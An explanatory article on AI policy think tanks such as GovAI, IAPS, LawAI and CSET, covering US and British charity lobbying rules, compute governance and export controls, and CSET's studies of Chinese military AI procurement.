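# AI Governance Think Tanks and Policy Research Organizations

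## What is an AI policy think tank?

A think tank is an organization outside the ordinary civil service that produces research to inform policy. An AI policy think tank does this for AI governance, meaning the laws, policies, standards and institutions that direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. Its staff write reports and short briefings, collect data, comment on draft rules and testify before legislatures. These organizations disagree about what the problem is. Some worry about a catastrophe that very capable systems could cause, some about competition with China, and some about the harm that existing systems do to people's rights. Others think the larger danger is regulation that stifles a useful technology.

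### Lobbyists, company teams and campaigns

Lobbying firms, law firms and AI companies also comment on AI policy. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can let the government examine their most capable models before release. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, was warier, with the subtitle "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". In October, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which argued against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith alone, without evidence that others can verify.

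The organizations that produce these similar-looking documents differ in whom they answer to. A lobbying firm works for paying clients who want a particular decision. An AI company's policy team works for the company, however good its research. An advocacy campaign starts from the outcome it wants and looks for ways to achieve it. PauseAI, for example, campaigns for a halt to the training of the most powerful models. A think tank, at least in principle, decides what to recommend based on its research.

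Company teams also have access to government that few researchers can match. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google met the government about cybersecurity while officials were developing the June order, the Miami Herald reported, and all three welcomed the result. Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order on May 21. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks called him and argued that the order's 90-day review window would slow American companies against China. The order he signed in June has a window of up to 30 days. BGR mentions only Sacks, and describes his role only as reported, so the details are uncertain, but neither account says that a policy paper contributed to the change. Industry has also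 become more prominent at congressional hearings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 102 AI-related witnesses in 2025, against 5 in 2017, and industry's share of them rose from 13% to 37%.

These categories overlap. Many think tanks have settled views, and some accept money from companies with a stake in their conclusions. Charities may do a little lobbying, and some have a sister organization that does much more. People also move between these jobs and government. The BGR analysis gives the opinion of a managing director who used to be counsel to Vice President JD Vance, and think tanks recruit from the same offices. What an organization calls itself is therefore a weak guide. It is more useful to ask who chose the question, who paid for the work, and whether it could have reached the opposite conclusion.

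### Four forms

A contract research organization studies questions that a client, usually a government agency, pays it to answer. The best-known is RAND, a nonprofit that grew out of a US Air Force project after the Second World War. RAND runs several federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs, which are non-government bodies that work for a US agency under a long-term contract. The arrangement can give researchers access to officials and to secret information, but the client has a large say in what they study and sometimes in what they may publish.

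University centers operate under a university's name, and the university employs their staff. One example is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose location in Washington suits it to quick work for officials. CSET also maintains AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies.

An independent institute has its own board and no parent body, so it can study any subject that donors will fund. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as part of the University of Oxford and became a separate nonprofit in 2021.

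The Cato Institute in Washington is a think tank with a declared political outlook, libertarianism. Readers can guess which way a Cato paper on AI licensing will lean. That leaning is a reason to look hard for evidence the paper leaves out, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. A declared leaning is also easier to allow for than a hidden one. The four forms also overlap. For example, RAND accepts grants as well as contracts, and a university center may depend on a few donors as heavily as any independent institute.

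### What US tax law allows

Many American think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so they pay no income tax and their donors can deduct gifts. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that these charities may not intervene in election campaigns at all and that lobbying must be "no substantial part" of what they do.

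By default, "substantial" has no numerical definition. Courts consider how much time a charity devotes to lobbying and how central lobbying is to its purpose, and they have accepted lobbying shares of between 5% and 20% of spending. A public charity can choose a numerical test instead. Its yearly lobbying allowance is then 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable work, 15% of the second $500,000, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A think tank that spends $3 million a year can spend $300,000 of it on lobbying. The ceiling takes effect at $17 million, so an institute that spends $100 million can devote only 1% of it to lobbying. The limits on appeals to the general public are a quarter as high. A charity that exceeds its allowance pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it loses its exemption if it normally spends more than one and a half times the allowance.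 Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities had chosen this test. Private foundations, which fund much think-tank research, can't choose it and must generally pay a 20% tax on any lobbying expenditure.

Section 501(c)(4) covers "social welfare" organizations. These can lobby without limit in pursuit of their purpose and can take some part in elections, as long as that is not their main activity. Their donors generally get no deduction. A group can have both deductible donations and unlimited lobbying by running two organizations, as the Supreme Court noted in 1983 when it upheld the lobbying limit in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, does this with its lobbying partner, Heritage Action.

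### Why "technical assistance" can fall outside the limits

Much of the help that think tanks give lawmakers doesn't count as lobbying. Under the eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, the federal regulation for charities that choose the numerical test, a message to a legislator is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. One exception covers technical advice or assistance given in response to a written request from a legislative body or committee. A think tank whose experts review a draft AI bill at a committee's written request is therefore not lobbying, even if they tell the committee that a clause is a mistake.

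Whether advice to legislators counts as lobbying depends partly on who asked for it. In one of the regulation's examples, a senator's aide writes to an organization for more information and receives a letter that takes a position on a bill. The exception for technical advice does not cover the letter because the request came from one aide, not a committee. Similarly, a witness who answers an official request is generally not lobbying, but an organization that submits testimony against a bill on its own initiative is.

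A second exception covers "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Despite the name, the research may take a side if it gives the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. The regulation gives the example of a pesticide study which concludes that a pending Senate bill to ban the chemical is "much needed" and names the undecided senators on the committee. The study still counts as research, but it would become lobbying if it included a sentence telling readers to write to those senators.

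The limits also apply only to legislation. Under this regulation, an organization isn't lobbying when it sends an agency a full set of proposed rules for carrying out a new statute, and Chung notes that contact with executive bodies on matters other than legislation generally doesn't count as lobbying either. This matters for AI because most of the federal policies in the timeline below came from the executive branch. A charity could have spent its whole budget advising officials on chip controls or executive orders without using any of its lobbying allowance. Separate laws on registering and disclosing lobbyists may still apply to such contacts.

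### The British approach

In England and Wales, the legal test is an organization's purpose, with no percentage to calculate. According to the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities*, no charity may exist for a political purpose, including changing the law or government policy. A charity may press for such a change to support its charitable aims, and may put all its resources into doing so for a time, as long as this doesn't become its reason for existing. For example, the regulator would reject an organization set up to oppose a new airport runway, but would accept an environmental charity that opposed the government's airports policy as one part of wider work. Neither may support a political party.

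Many British think tanks are charities for the advancement of education. In the Charity Commission's *Yes, political think tanks deserve their charitable status* (2024), its then chair, Orlando Fraser, wrote that a think tank may favor solutions from the left or the right, but that the regulator expects open-minded research and conclusions that are not "predetermined". He added that the commission would rarely step in over claims of political bias. Civil Society's *Charity Commission chair rejects calls for think tanks to lose charity status* (2024) reported that Fraser said at an event that week that the regulator's 2018 alert to think tanks was no longer in effect and that publishing a list of donors was voluntary.

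It is less clear how firmly the commission enforces that standard on think tanks. In March 2024 campaigners complained about the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. The commission at first declined to act, then opened a case in May 2025 into perceptions of political bias, opaque funding and predetermined positions. It closed the case later that year after issuing guidance, according to Civil Society's *Regulator issues guidance to think tank and closes case*. British groups can also split in two, much as American ones do. The Charity Commission's *The Global Warming Policy Foundation* (2014) accepted that a charity may have a non-charitable arm for work that charity law prohibits, if the charitable arm keeps its independence.

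### Frontier models, compute and export controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Compute is the chips and computing power that developers use to train and run models. Policymakers are interested in compute because it is easier to measure than intelligence or danger, and because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

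A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order set one at 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take just under four months of nonstop running to reach it. The EU AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks) poses "systemic risk".

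A compute threshold lets a developer work out before training starts whether the rule will apply. But compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and better training methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. Under the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency instead decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their skill at cyber operations. These tests measure the danger that worries officials more directly, but outsiders cannot check where the line is drawn, and a developer has to ask the government whether a model is covered.

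Export controls are government limits on selling specified goods to specified countries. In AI, they apply mainly to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Supporters reason that a country without enough of these chips will struggle to train its own frontier models.

### A timeline of the main policies

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A year later Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which required developers of models above a compute threshold to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and called for an AI Action Plan (Ropes & Gray). The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its first bans applied from February 2, 2025, and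 its duties for providers of general-purpose AI from August 2, 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The US Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposed more than 90 federal actions by CIO Dive's count. They included removing regulations and, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, considering a state's approach to AI when making federal funding decisions. That same month the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for legislation. Executive Order 14409, on testing frontier models, followed in June 2026. Officials completed the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).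 It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing.

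## Which institutes were founded to study the governance of advanced AI?

GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concentrate on the most capable AI systems and what governments should do about them. Many other think tanks that publish on AI came to it from another subject, such as defense, trade or civil rights. GovAI, IAPS and LawAI also run fellowships for people who want to work in the field. GovAI and IAPS have done a lot of their work on compute, particularly the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling or monitoring the chips it depends on.

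### GovAI from Yale to London

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has several founding dates because it grew out of research groups led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the Global Politics of AI Research Group began at Yale in 2016 and the Governance of AI Program began at Oxford in 2017. The Centre succeeded them in 2018 as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied humanity's long-term prospects. GovAI now uses the Yale group's 2016 start as its founding date.

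The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023) describes a $276,000 grant to Dafoe at Yale to study Chinese AI research and policy thinking, relations between governments and AI companies, whether states could verify agreements about AI, and which properties of AI systems might affect states' strategies. These topics had so far inspired "very little academic work". In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) turned such questions into a research agenda for the new field. This work was speculative at the time. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's executive director, recalls in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the most impressive AI systems of 2016 "were more or less toys", good at Go and Atari games.

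GovAI left Oxford in 2021 because DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offered Dafoe a senior job. The university would not let him hold both posts, and the center's status at Oxford depended on him. GovAI also said that a nonprofit would have much less administration and that most of the center's members already worked elsewhere. It did not mention that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen fundraising and hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2020. FHI closed on April 16, 2024, after the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff, according to the institute's website.

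GovAI became independent of the University of Oxford in 2021 but was not yet a separate legal body. It stayed in the same Oxford building as FHI and relied on a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that takes in a project's donations and handles its administration. Its sponsor was first the Centre for Effective Altruism and later Effective Ventures. In 2024 GovAI became independent of its sponsor by setting up its own American charity, with a British company as its subsidiary, and GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) calls it "an entirely independent organization" from then on. It moved its main office to London in April 2025. In November 2026 GovAI (2026) announced a permanent office in Washington and said it hoped to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens.

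Dafoe's move also raised a question about GovAI's independence. GovAI first planned to keep him as co-leader, and a commenter on the announcement objected that an employee of an Alphabet company would be helping to run an institute that studies how states should regulate AI companies. GovAI replied that anyone with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decision, and that it had seldom taken a position in its work on whether there should be more or less regulation. When GovAI relaunched, Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe was president, an advisory role. Dafoe left the board in 2024, but GovAI still works closely with AI companies. It comments on their safety frameworks (published policies on which model risks they will not accept and how they will prevent them) and publishes research on whether such frameworks are good enough.

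### GovAI's research and fellowships

GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, including visiting researchers, up from about 30 a year earlier. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024, though some of that paid for fitting out the London office. GovAI sorts its 2025 research into six workstreams.

| Workstream | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | A study of AI companies' policies that let them relax safeguards when a competitor releases a risky model |
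| Threat modeling | A method for turning the results of model tests into estimates of the risk of a biological attack |
| US policy | A cost comparison of data centers in the United States and the United Arab Emirates |
| Economics of AI | A randomized trial of AI tools in legal work |
| Regulatory design | A forecast of how many models will exceed various compute thresholds by 2028 |
| Agent governance | Proposals for systems that tie an AI agent's actions to a responsible person |

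Some of this work has little to do with catastrophe. In the legal trial, productivity rose by 34% to 140% on most of the tasks tested. In the data center study, Amelia Michael modeled a 100-megawatt site in the United States and one in the Emirates. She found similar total costs, with cheaper energy in the United States and cheaper construction in the Emirates. That suggests American companies are building in the Gulf for some other reason, such as subsidies or hedging against delays at home. The estimate is provisional because nobody had yet built a data center of that size in the Emirates.

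The other half of GovAI's work is training people, mainly through a three-month fellowship in London or Washington. Each fellow completes a supervised research project and meets people who work in the field. Applications rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025, when there were more than 200 for each place.

The number of fellows in 2025 is less clear. Garfinkel writes that 74 people took part in the full-time program, but the training chapter of the same report gives 81, and GovAI does not explain the difference. Part-time fellows may account for it, since GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* offers part-time places to some people who already work in Washington, but GovAI has not confirmed that any took part in 2025. The higher figure is the right one for comparisons over time because GovAI's stated growth of 125% from 36 fellows in 2024 gives exactly 81.

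About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish, according to GovAI. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. It is hard to say how much of this the fellowship caused, because a program that turns away more than 99% of applicants picks people who would have had good prospects anyway. In a 2024 survey, alumni estimated on average that the fellowship had sped up their careers by a year and would increase their impact by 50%, but GovAI had no comparison group of rejected applicants.

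GovAI also gives researchers one-year visiting posts, which went to 15 people in 2025. It sent some staff on temporary postings to Britain's technology ministry and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Washington it runs a free evening course for people who work in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. It now offers people who want to start a new organization a salaried year, plus $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders.

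### IAPS and its compute team

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) came out of Rethink Priorities, a California-based think tank. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities' AI governance and strategy team aimed to reduce catastrophic risks by producing concrete recommendations and building "talent pipelines" for the field (Rethink Priorities, 2023). Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes the new institute's mission in nearly the same words, so IAPS appears to be that team under a new name. Rethink Priorities is its fiscal sponsor, and IAPS answers to the Rethink Priorities board, according to IAPS's *Governance*. IAPS takes no money from for-profit organizations.

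The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is smaller than GovAI and more involved in day-to-day policymaking in Washington. It writes long reports, as well as short briefings when officials need them quickly. By its own count, in 2025 it published eight major reports, hired ten people and chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants (IAPS, 2025). One report proposed "differential access", which means giving defenders better access than attackers to AI tools for cybersecurity.

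The compute policy team works on enforcing export controls, on security features for chips and on protecting the supply chain. IAPS's *Compute Policy* lists eight people. Two came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, and another was head of AI policy at the British Treasury. Two are former GovAI fellows. The team has collected evidence that smugglers take large numbers of advanced chips into China and has designed a way to check a chip's location. When the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, the team wrote a memo explaining the new rules.

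### LawAI

LawAI does legal research, advises governments, academics and companies, and trains lawyers and others through fellowships. Its staff grew from 20 to 28 in 2025, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, and applications for its research fellowship were nine and a half times higher than the year before. Its US team published seven pieces that year, and reporters asked its members to explain the executive order on state AI laws.

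LawAI's most distinctive idea is "law-following AI". Developers would build AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to refuse an instruction from their user if it were illegal. GovAI's work on agents addresses the same worry through measures outside the agent, such as protocols that identify its user so that a business dealing with it can hold somebody responsible. The two approaches could work together. LawAI's would depend on the agent recognizing which acts are illegal, which is often difficult even for lawyers, and GovAI's would depend on many companies adopting the same protocols.

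### Why these groups chose compute

Developers make AI models from data, algorithms and compute. A government that wants to know who is training a frontier model, or to stop them, has to monitor or control at least one of these. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues argued that compute is the best one to target, based on four of its properties. GovAI, whose researchers contributed, describes the paper as the first major report on the benefits and limits of governing AI through compute.

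Compute is easier to detect than a dataset or an algorithm, which can fit on a portable drive. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity and produce a lot of heat.

Computing power is also excludable, which means a seller or a government can keep someone from getting it. A chip in one data center is not available to another. But anyone who reads a paper describing an algorithm can use it, and its inventor cannot take it back.

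Officials can also measure compute, which makes rules like the 10^26 threshold possible. There is no similar unit for the quality of a dataset or an algorithm.

Finally, few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. A few governments can therefore regulate the whole supply through these companies, whereas restricting algorithms would mean policing researchers all over the world.

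Several policies follow from this. A government can require developers to report large training runs, as Biden's 2023 order did, or block chip exports to certain countries. It can ask cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to check on their biggest customers. It could also require chips to have built-in features for verifying or limiting how they are used. Sastry and colleagues warned that some of these ideas are much closer to ready than others. Export controls are already in force, while many of the chip features are still being designed.

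### Objections and replies

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the models with a given ability. Suppose improvements halve the compute needed for that ability every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take 10^25 in a little over three years, and a rule that starts at 10^26 would not cover it. Regulators could lower the threshold, but training budgets are also growing, so a lower threshold would cover many ordinary models too.

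Defenders of compute governance reply that the developers with the most chips also benefit from better algorithms. These developers will usually be the first to reach a new ability, including a dangerous one, so a threshold that follows the frontier gives officials some warning before the ability spreads. This seems right, but it only justifies using compute to gain time and doesn't offer a way to permanently prevent others from getting the ability.

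Distributed training makes detection harder because a developer could divide a training run among many small sites, none of which would look unusual. Chips have to exchange results constantly during training, and slow connections leave them waiting, but researchers have found ways to exchange less. One counterargument is that the developer still needs about as many chips in total, so regulators who track chip sales could notice even if those who look for large buildings could not.

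But tracking sales works only if the chips stay with their buyers, and the smuggling that IAPS documented shows that many don't. A company can also rent chips from a cloud provider in another country. IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* highlights a proposal for escalating restrictions on such remote access. Each of these fixes gives the government more people to watch, which makes the policy more expensive and intrusive than the simple argument about a few chipmakers suggests.

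Reasoning models create another gap because they can give better answers by doing more computation on each question after training, which makes training compute a weaker measure of what a model can do. Fine-tuning, in which a second developer adapts a finished model with a little extra training, has a similar effect. GovAI has published work on both problems, including a 2025 paper on run-time computation by Toby Ord, a member of its board. One reply is that running a model also takes chips, so a country short of them can run fewer copies or use less computation on each question. That is a good defense of export controls but not of training thresholds, which would have to count run-time computation or give way to direct tests of what models can do, as in the White House's June 2026 order.

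The objection about privacy and power would apply even if compute governance worked perfectly. A chip that reports its location, or a cloud company that reports on its customers, is a means of surveillance. Whoever decides who gets chips has power over the whole industry. Sastry and colleagues accepted that careless versions of the policy carry "significant risks" involving privacy, the economy and the centralization of power, and they proposed guardrails. Engineers can reduce the privacy problem, and IAPS describes its own location check as "privacy preserving". But engineers can't do much about the concentration of power, which depends on who controls the system and how the law limits their control.

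The record of the chip controls so far doesn't settle the argument. At the end of 2025, about three years after the controls began, IAPS itself wrote that highly capable Chinese models "now dominate open source", meaning models that anyone can download. Critics can call that a failure. Supporters can answer that Chinese developers would have done even better with unlimited chips, and that smuggling is a reason to enforce the controls properly. Deciding between them requires estimating how good Chinese models would be without the controls, which is very uncertain.

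### What the institutes share, and where they differ

All three institutes expect AI to become far more capable, and they think governments lack the expertise to deal with it. IAPS and LawAI each published work in 2025 on how to bring technical experts into government quickly during an AI-related national security crisis. The institutes also draw on the same pool of people. GovAI lists LawAI among the places where its 2025 fellows found jobs, and the interim head of CSET, the Georgetown center, sits on GovAI's board.

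Some of this closeness comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. When GovAI left Oxford, it explained the decision on the movement's online forum and spoke of supporting the "longtermist" AI governance community. Longtermists believe that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks today, and many of them worry about human extinction.

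The institutes now describe themselves in more conventional terms. IAPS was founded to reduce risks from frontier AI, and now says it helps leaders "protect innovation while navigating high-magnitude risks and opportunities". GovAI studies which existing regulations governments may need to amend or remove, and how armed forces could adopt AI. This change is probably partly because the institutes' interests broadened as AI spread through the economy, and partly because they adapted their language to policymakers in Washington who care more about growth and competition with China.

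Their research also differs on what governments should do. Work on compute examines ways to restrict or monitor access to powerful AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, argues that restrictions become less practical as more developers reach the frontier, and that they block useful applications along with harmful ones. It therefore recommends also preparing society to withstand misuse, for example by defending elections and computer networks. Heim and GovAI's research director, Markus Anderljung, co-wrote both this paper and the one on compute, so the disagreement is partly about how long restrictions can work and how much governments should spend preparing for when they fail.

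Researchers also differ on how detailed the law should be. A regulator can require developers to make their systems safe and leave the method to them, or it can prescribe a particular test. A general requirement is easier to keep up to date but harder to enforce. Jonas Schuett and colleagues at GovAI argued in 2024 that the right balance varies between requirements and changes over time. Their colleague Peter Wills argued for supervision, in which officials oversee each frontier developer continuously. LawAI's theme for 2026 is "radical optionality", meaning policies that keep governments' choices open while nobody knows how fast AI will progress. An institute that expects very powerful systems within a few years has reason to want binding rules before those systems arrive.

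## How did AI become a subject for national-security think tanks?

Defense and foreign-policy researchers mostly took up AI because they worried that a rival country might make better use of it than the United States, whereas GovAI and IAPS began with the worry that very capable AI could be dangerous whoever builds it. In 2018 Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. One of its commissioners, Jason Matheny, founded CSET at Georgetown University the following year. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* calls the center Washington's first think tank "focused entirely on security and emerging technology".

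### The gap that CSET set out to fill

Matheny had directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, where he had to decide which technologies the country should develop and which it should prepare defenses against. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he said he usually made such decisions with less data and analysis than he wanted, often because time was short or he couldn't reach the right experts. Officials had become much more interested in AI over the previous four years, and think tanks had struggled to keep up. He therefore planned for CSET to concentrate on AI for its first two years before taking on other technologies.

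CSET started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. That made it the largest American center on AI policy, according to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. The founding team included a China analyst from the CIA, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court and a former chief analytics officer from the Department of Homeland Security.

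CSET is now best known for studying competition with China, but its founder and its funder also had other aims. Matheny thought the AI of 2019 was more fragile than powerful, and said a computer science undergraduate could fool most systems. He wanted countries to cooperate on safety even as they competed. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that national-security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. It hoped better advice would make them more careful. It also worried that CSET might draw so much attention to AI that governments would regulate it too early.

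### Data, languages and public tools

CSET employs analysts who read Chinese and data scientists who assemble large collections of research papers, patents and workforce records. Together they can answer questions using Chinese sources that few American officials could read.

CSET has put much of this material online since 2022. The free tools listed by its *Emerging Technology Observatory* include AGORA, the archive of AI laws and policies. The Map of Science groups the world's research papers by topic to show which fields are growing. The Supply Chain Explorer covers the steps in making an advanced chip, including where China has caught up and where it still lags. Scout finds Chinese-language writing on science and technology, and the observatory also offers English translations of more than 15,000 specialized Chinese terms.

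CSET's research teams cover military uses of AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology, the workforce, governance and China's efforts to acquire foreign technology. In 2020, two years before the October 2022 export controls, CSET published an early paper on why AI chips matter.

### A study of what China's military buys

The Chinese government has long wanted its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to use more technology from civilian companies and universities, a policy it calls military-civil fusion. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses the PLA's contract notices to identify its AI suppliers.

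A typical notice names the winner of a contract, up to three bidders and usually the price. The researchers searched notices from January 2023 to December 2024 for Chinese words connected with AI. They checked each candidate with a longer list of keywords and with an OpenAI language model, and a person decided when the two results differed. That left 2,857 notices with 1,560 winners. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's, and sorted them by ownership.

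| Type of supplier | Organizations | Total value, where known | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

State-owned companies received about 63% of the money. The leading one, the electronics group CETC, won 90 contracts. Companies that reported no state ownership, called "nontraditional vendors", won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but those contracts were much smaller. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010.

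The newcomers matter for American policy because most of them, like most of the universities, face no US sanctions. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute rated 22 as medium or low risk or did not include them in its tracker. East China Normal University, which the institute rated "low risk", won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate. An American university that checked a Chinese partner against the tracker could easily have missed its military work.

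The evidence has large gaps, most of which McFaul and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't include secret contracts. The notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. These contracts may therefore not be typical of the military's AI purchases. The definition of AI is also loose. The keywords for project titles include "data", "server" and "experiment", although a keyword match alone was not enough to include a notice.

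The ownership categories depend on what companies disclose. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, belonged until 2021 to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company with links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the group that took over iFlytek Digital. McFaul and colleagues expect that many other vendors have hidden or informal ties to the state.

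The study also reports a 16% increase in notices, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, but the increase is actually 20%. State-owned companies won 63% of the contracts they bid for and nontraditional vendors 61%, but these similar rates are weak evidence of even competition because a notice names no more than three bidders, so many losing bids are missing. Two years of data also can't show whether newcomers have a larger share than they used to.

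In their study, McFaul and Bresnick called it unclear whether the policy of military-civil fusion was responsible for the pattern they found. In the magazine *Foreign Policy*, they wrote more boldly that their data "leaves little doubt" that military-civil fusion has become a reality. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the study as an exclusive, and the chairman of the House committee on China spoke at a conference based partly on it, so many people probably saw the claim without the caveats.

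A sequel, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), turned from the sellers to what the PLA was asking for, using more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA wanted software to help commanders choose targets, tools for making and detecting deepfakes, and many systems for finding American ships and submarines. One request was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

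Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons. A request also doesn't show that any supplier could deliver. The work will be hard for outsiders to check because the documents are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual ones as too sensitive, though they invite readers to ask about sources.

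### CSET under Helen Toner

Helen Toner, who helped found CSET, became its interim executive director on September 2, 2025, as CSET (2025) announced. She replaced Dewey Murdick, who led the center for nearly five years. By late 2026, CSET had dropped "interim" from her listed title. Before joining the center, she worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate.

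Toner chose four priorities for 2026:

- analyzing the American and Chinese technology industries
- studying how the United States can responsibly use AI for national security
- building Project ATLAS, which uses language models to organize the world's scientific research and spot new areas of activity
- doing more on the security and governance of frontier AI

CSET's frontier work is closer to GovAI's. In the summer of 2025, CSET held a closed workshop on automating AI research, meaning using AI systems to build better ones. The experts disagreed strongly, and CSET's report described where they agreed and what data might resolve their disagreements. Toner considered the subject central to industry conversations but "largely absent" from policy debate.

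### How the older institutions took up AI

Most older foreign-policy think tanks added AI to existing work on defense, trade or China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has a program on AI and the future of war, as well as a laboratory that runs war games. Its *Superpowers and AGI* sets out how the United States or China might gain or lose power as artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning, roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

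The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) treats AI as one of several technologies that the United States needs. In *Tech Edge*, Featherston (2026) argues that no single breakthrough will win the contest, and that the country has to compete across many technologies, learn to build quickly and protect its home market from foreign competitors that don't follow market rules. In October 2026, CSIS appointed Chris Fall as vice president of its economic security and technology department (CSIS, 2026).

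The Brookings Institution also studies AI's effects within the United States, and some of its work on China questions whether the two countries are in a single race. *China is running multiple AI races* argues that constraints on China's industry and its government's priorities have led Chinese developers to pursue goals other than building the most capable models. If so, an American lead in those models might matter less than it seems, because China could be ahead in something else.

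Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has studied how Chinese officials write AI rules, treating China as a regulator as well as a rival. CSET's staff and many others write about AI and military power in *Foreign Affairs*, a magazine published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is newer and more narrowly focused, with the stated aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI and other technologies. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the national security commission on which Matheny served. When the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt founded SCSP to continue its work.

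### The case for putting competition first

Much of this research relies on the argument that AI will make economies and armed forces stronger, so the countries that use it best will gain power over the others. On this view, because China is the main rival of the United States in both AI and military strength, the United States should prioritize keeping its advantage in chips, attracting skilled researchers and getting its armed forces to use AI well.

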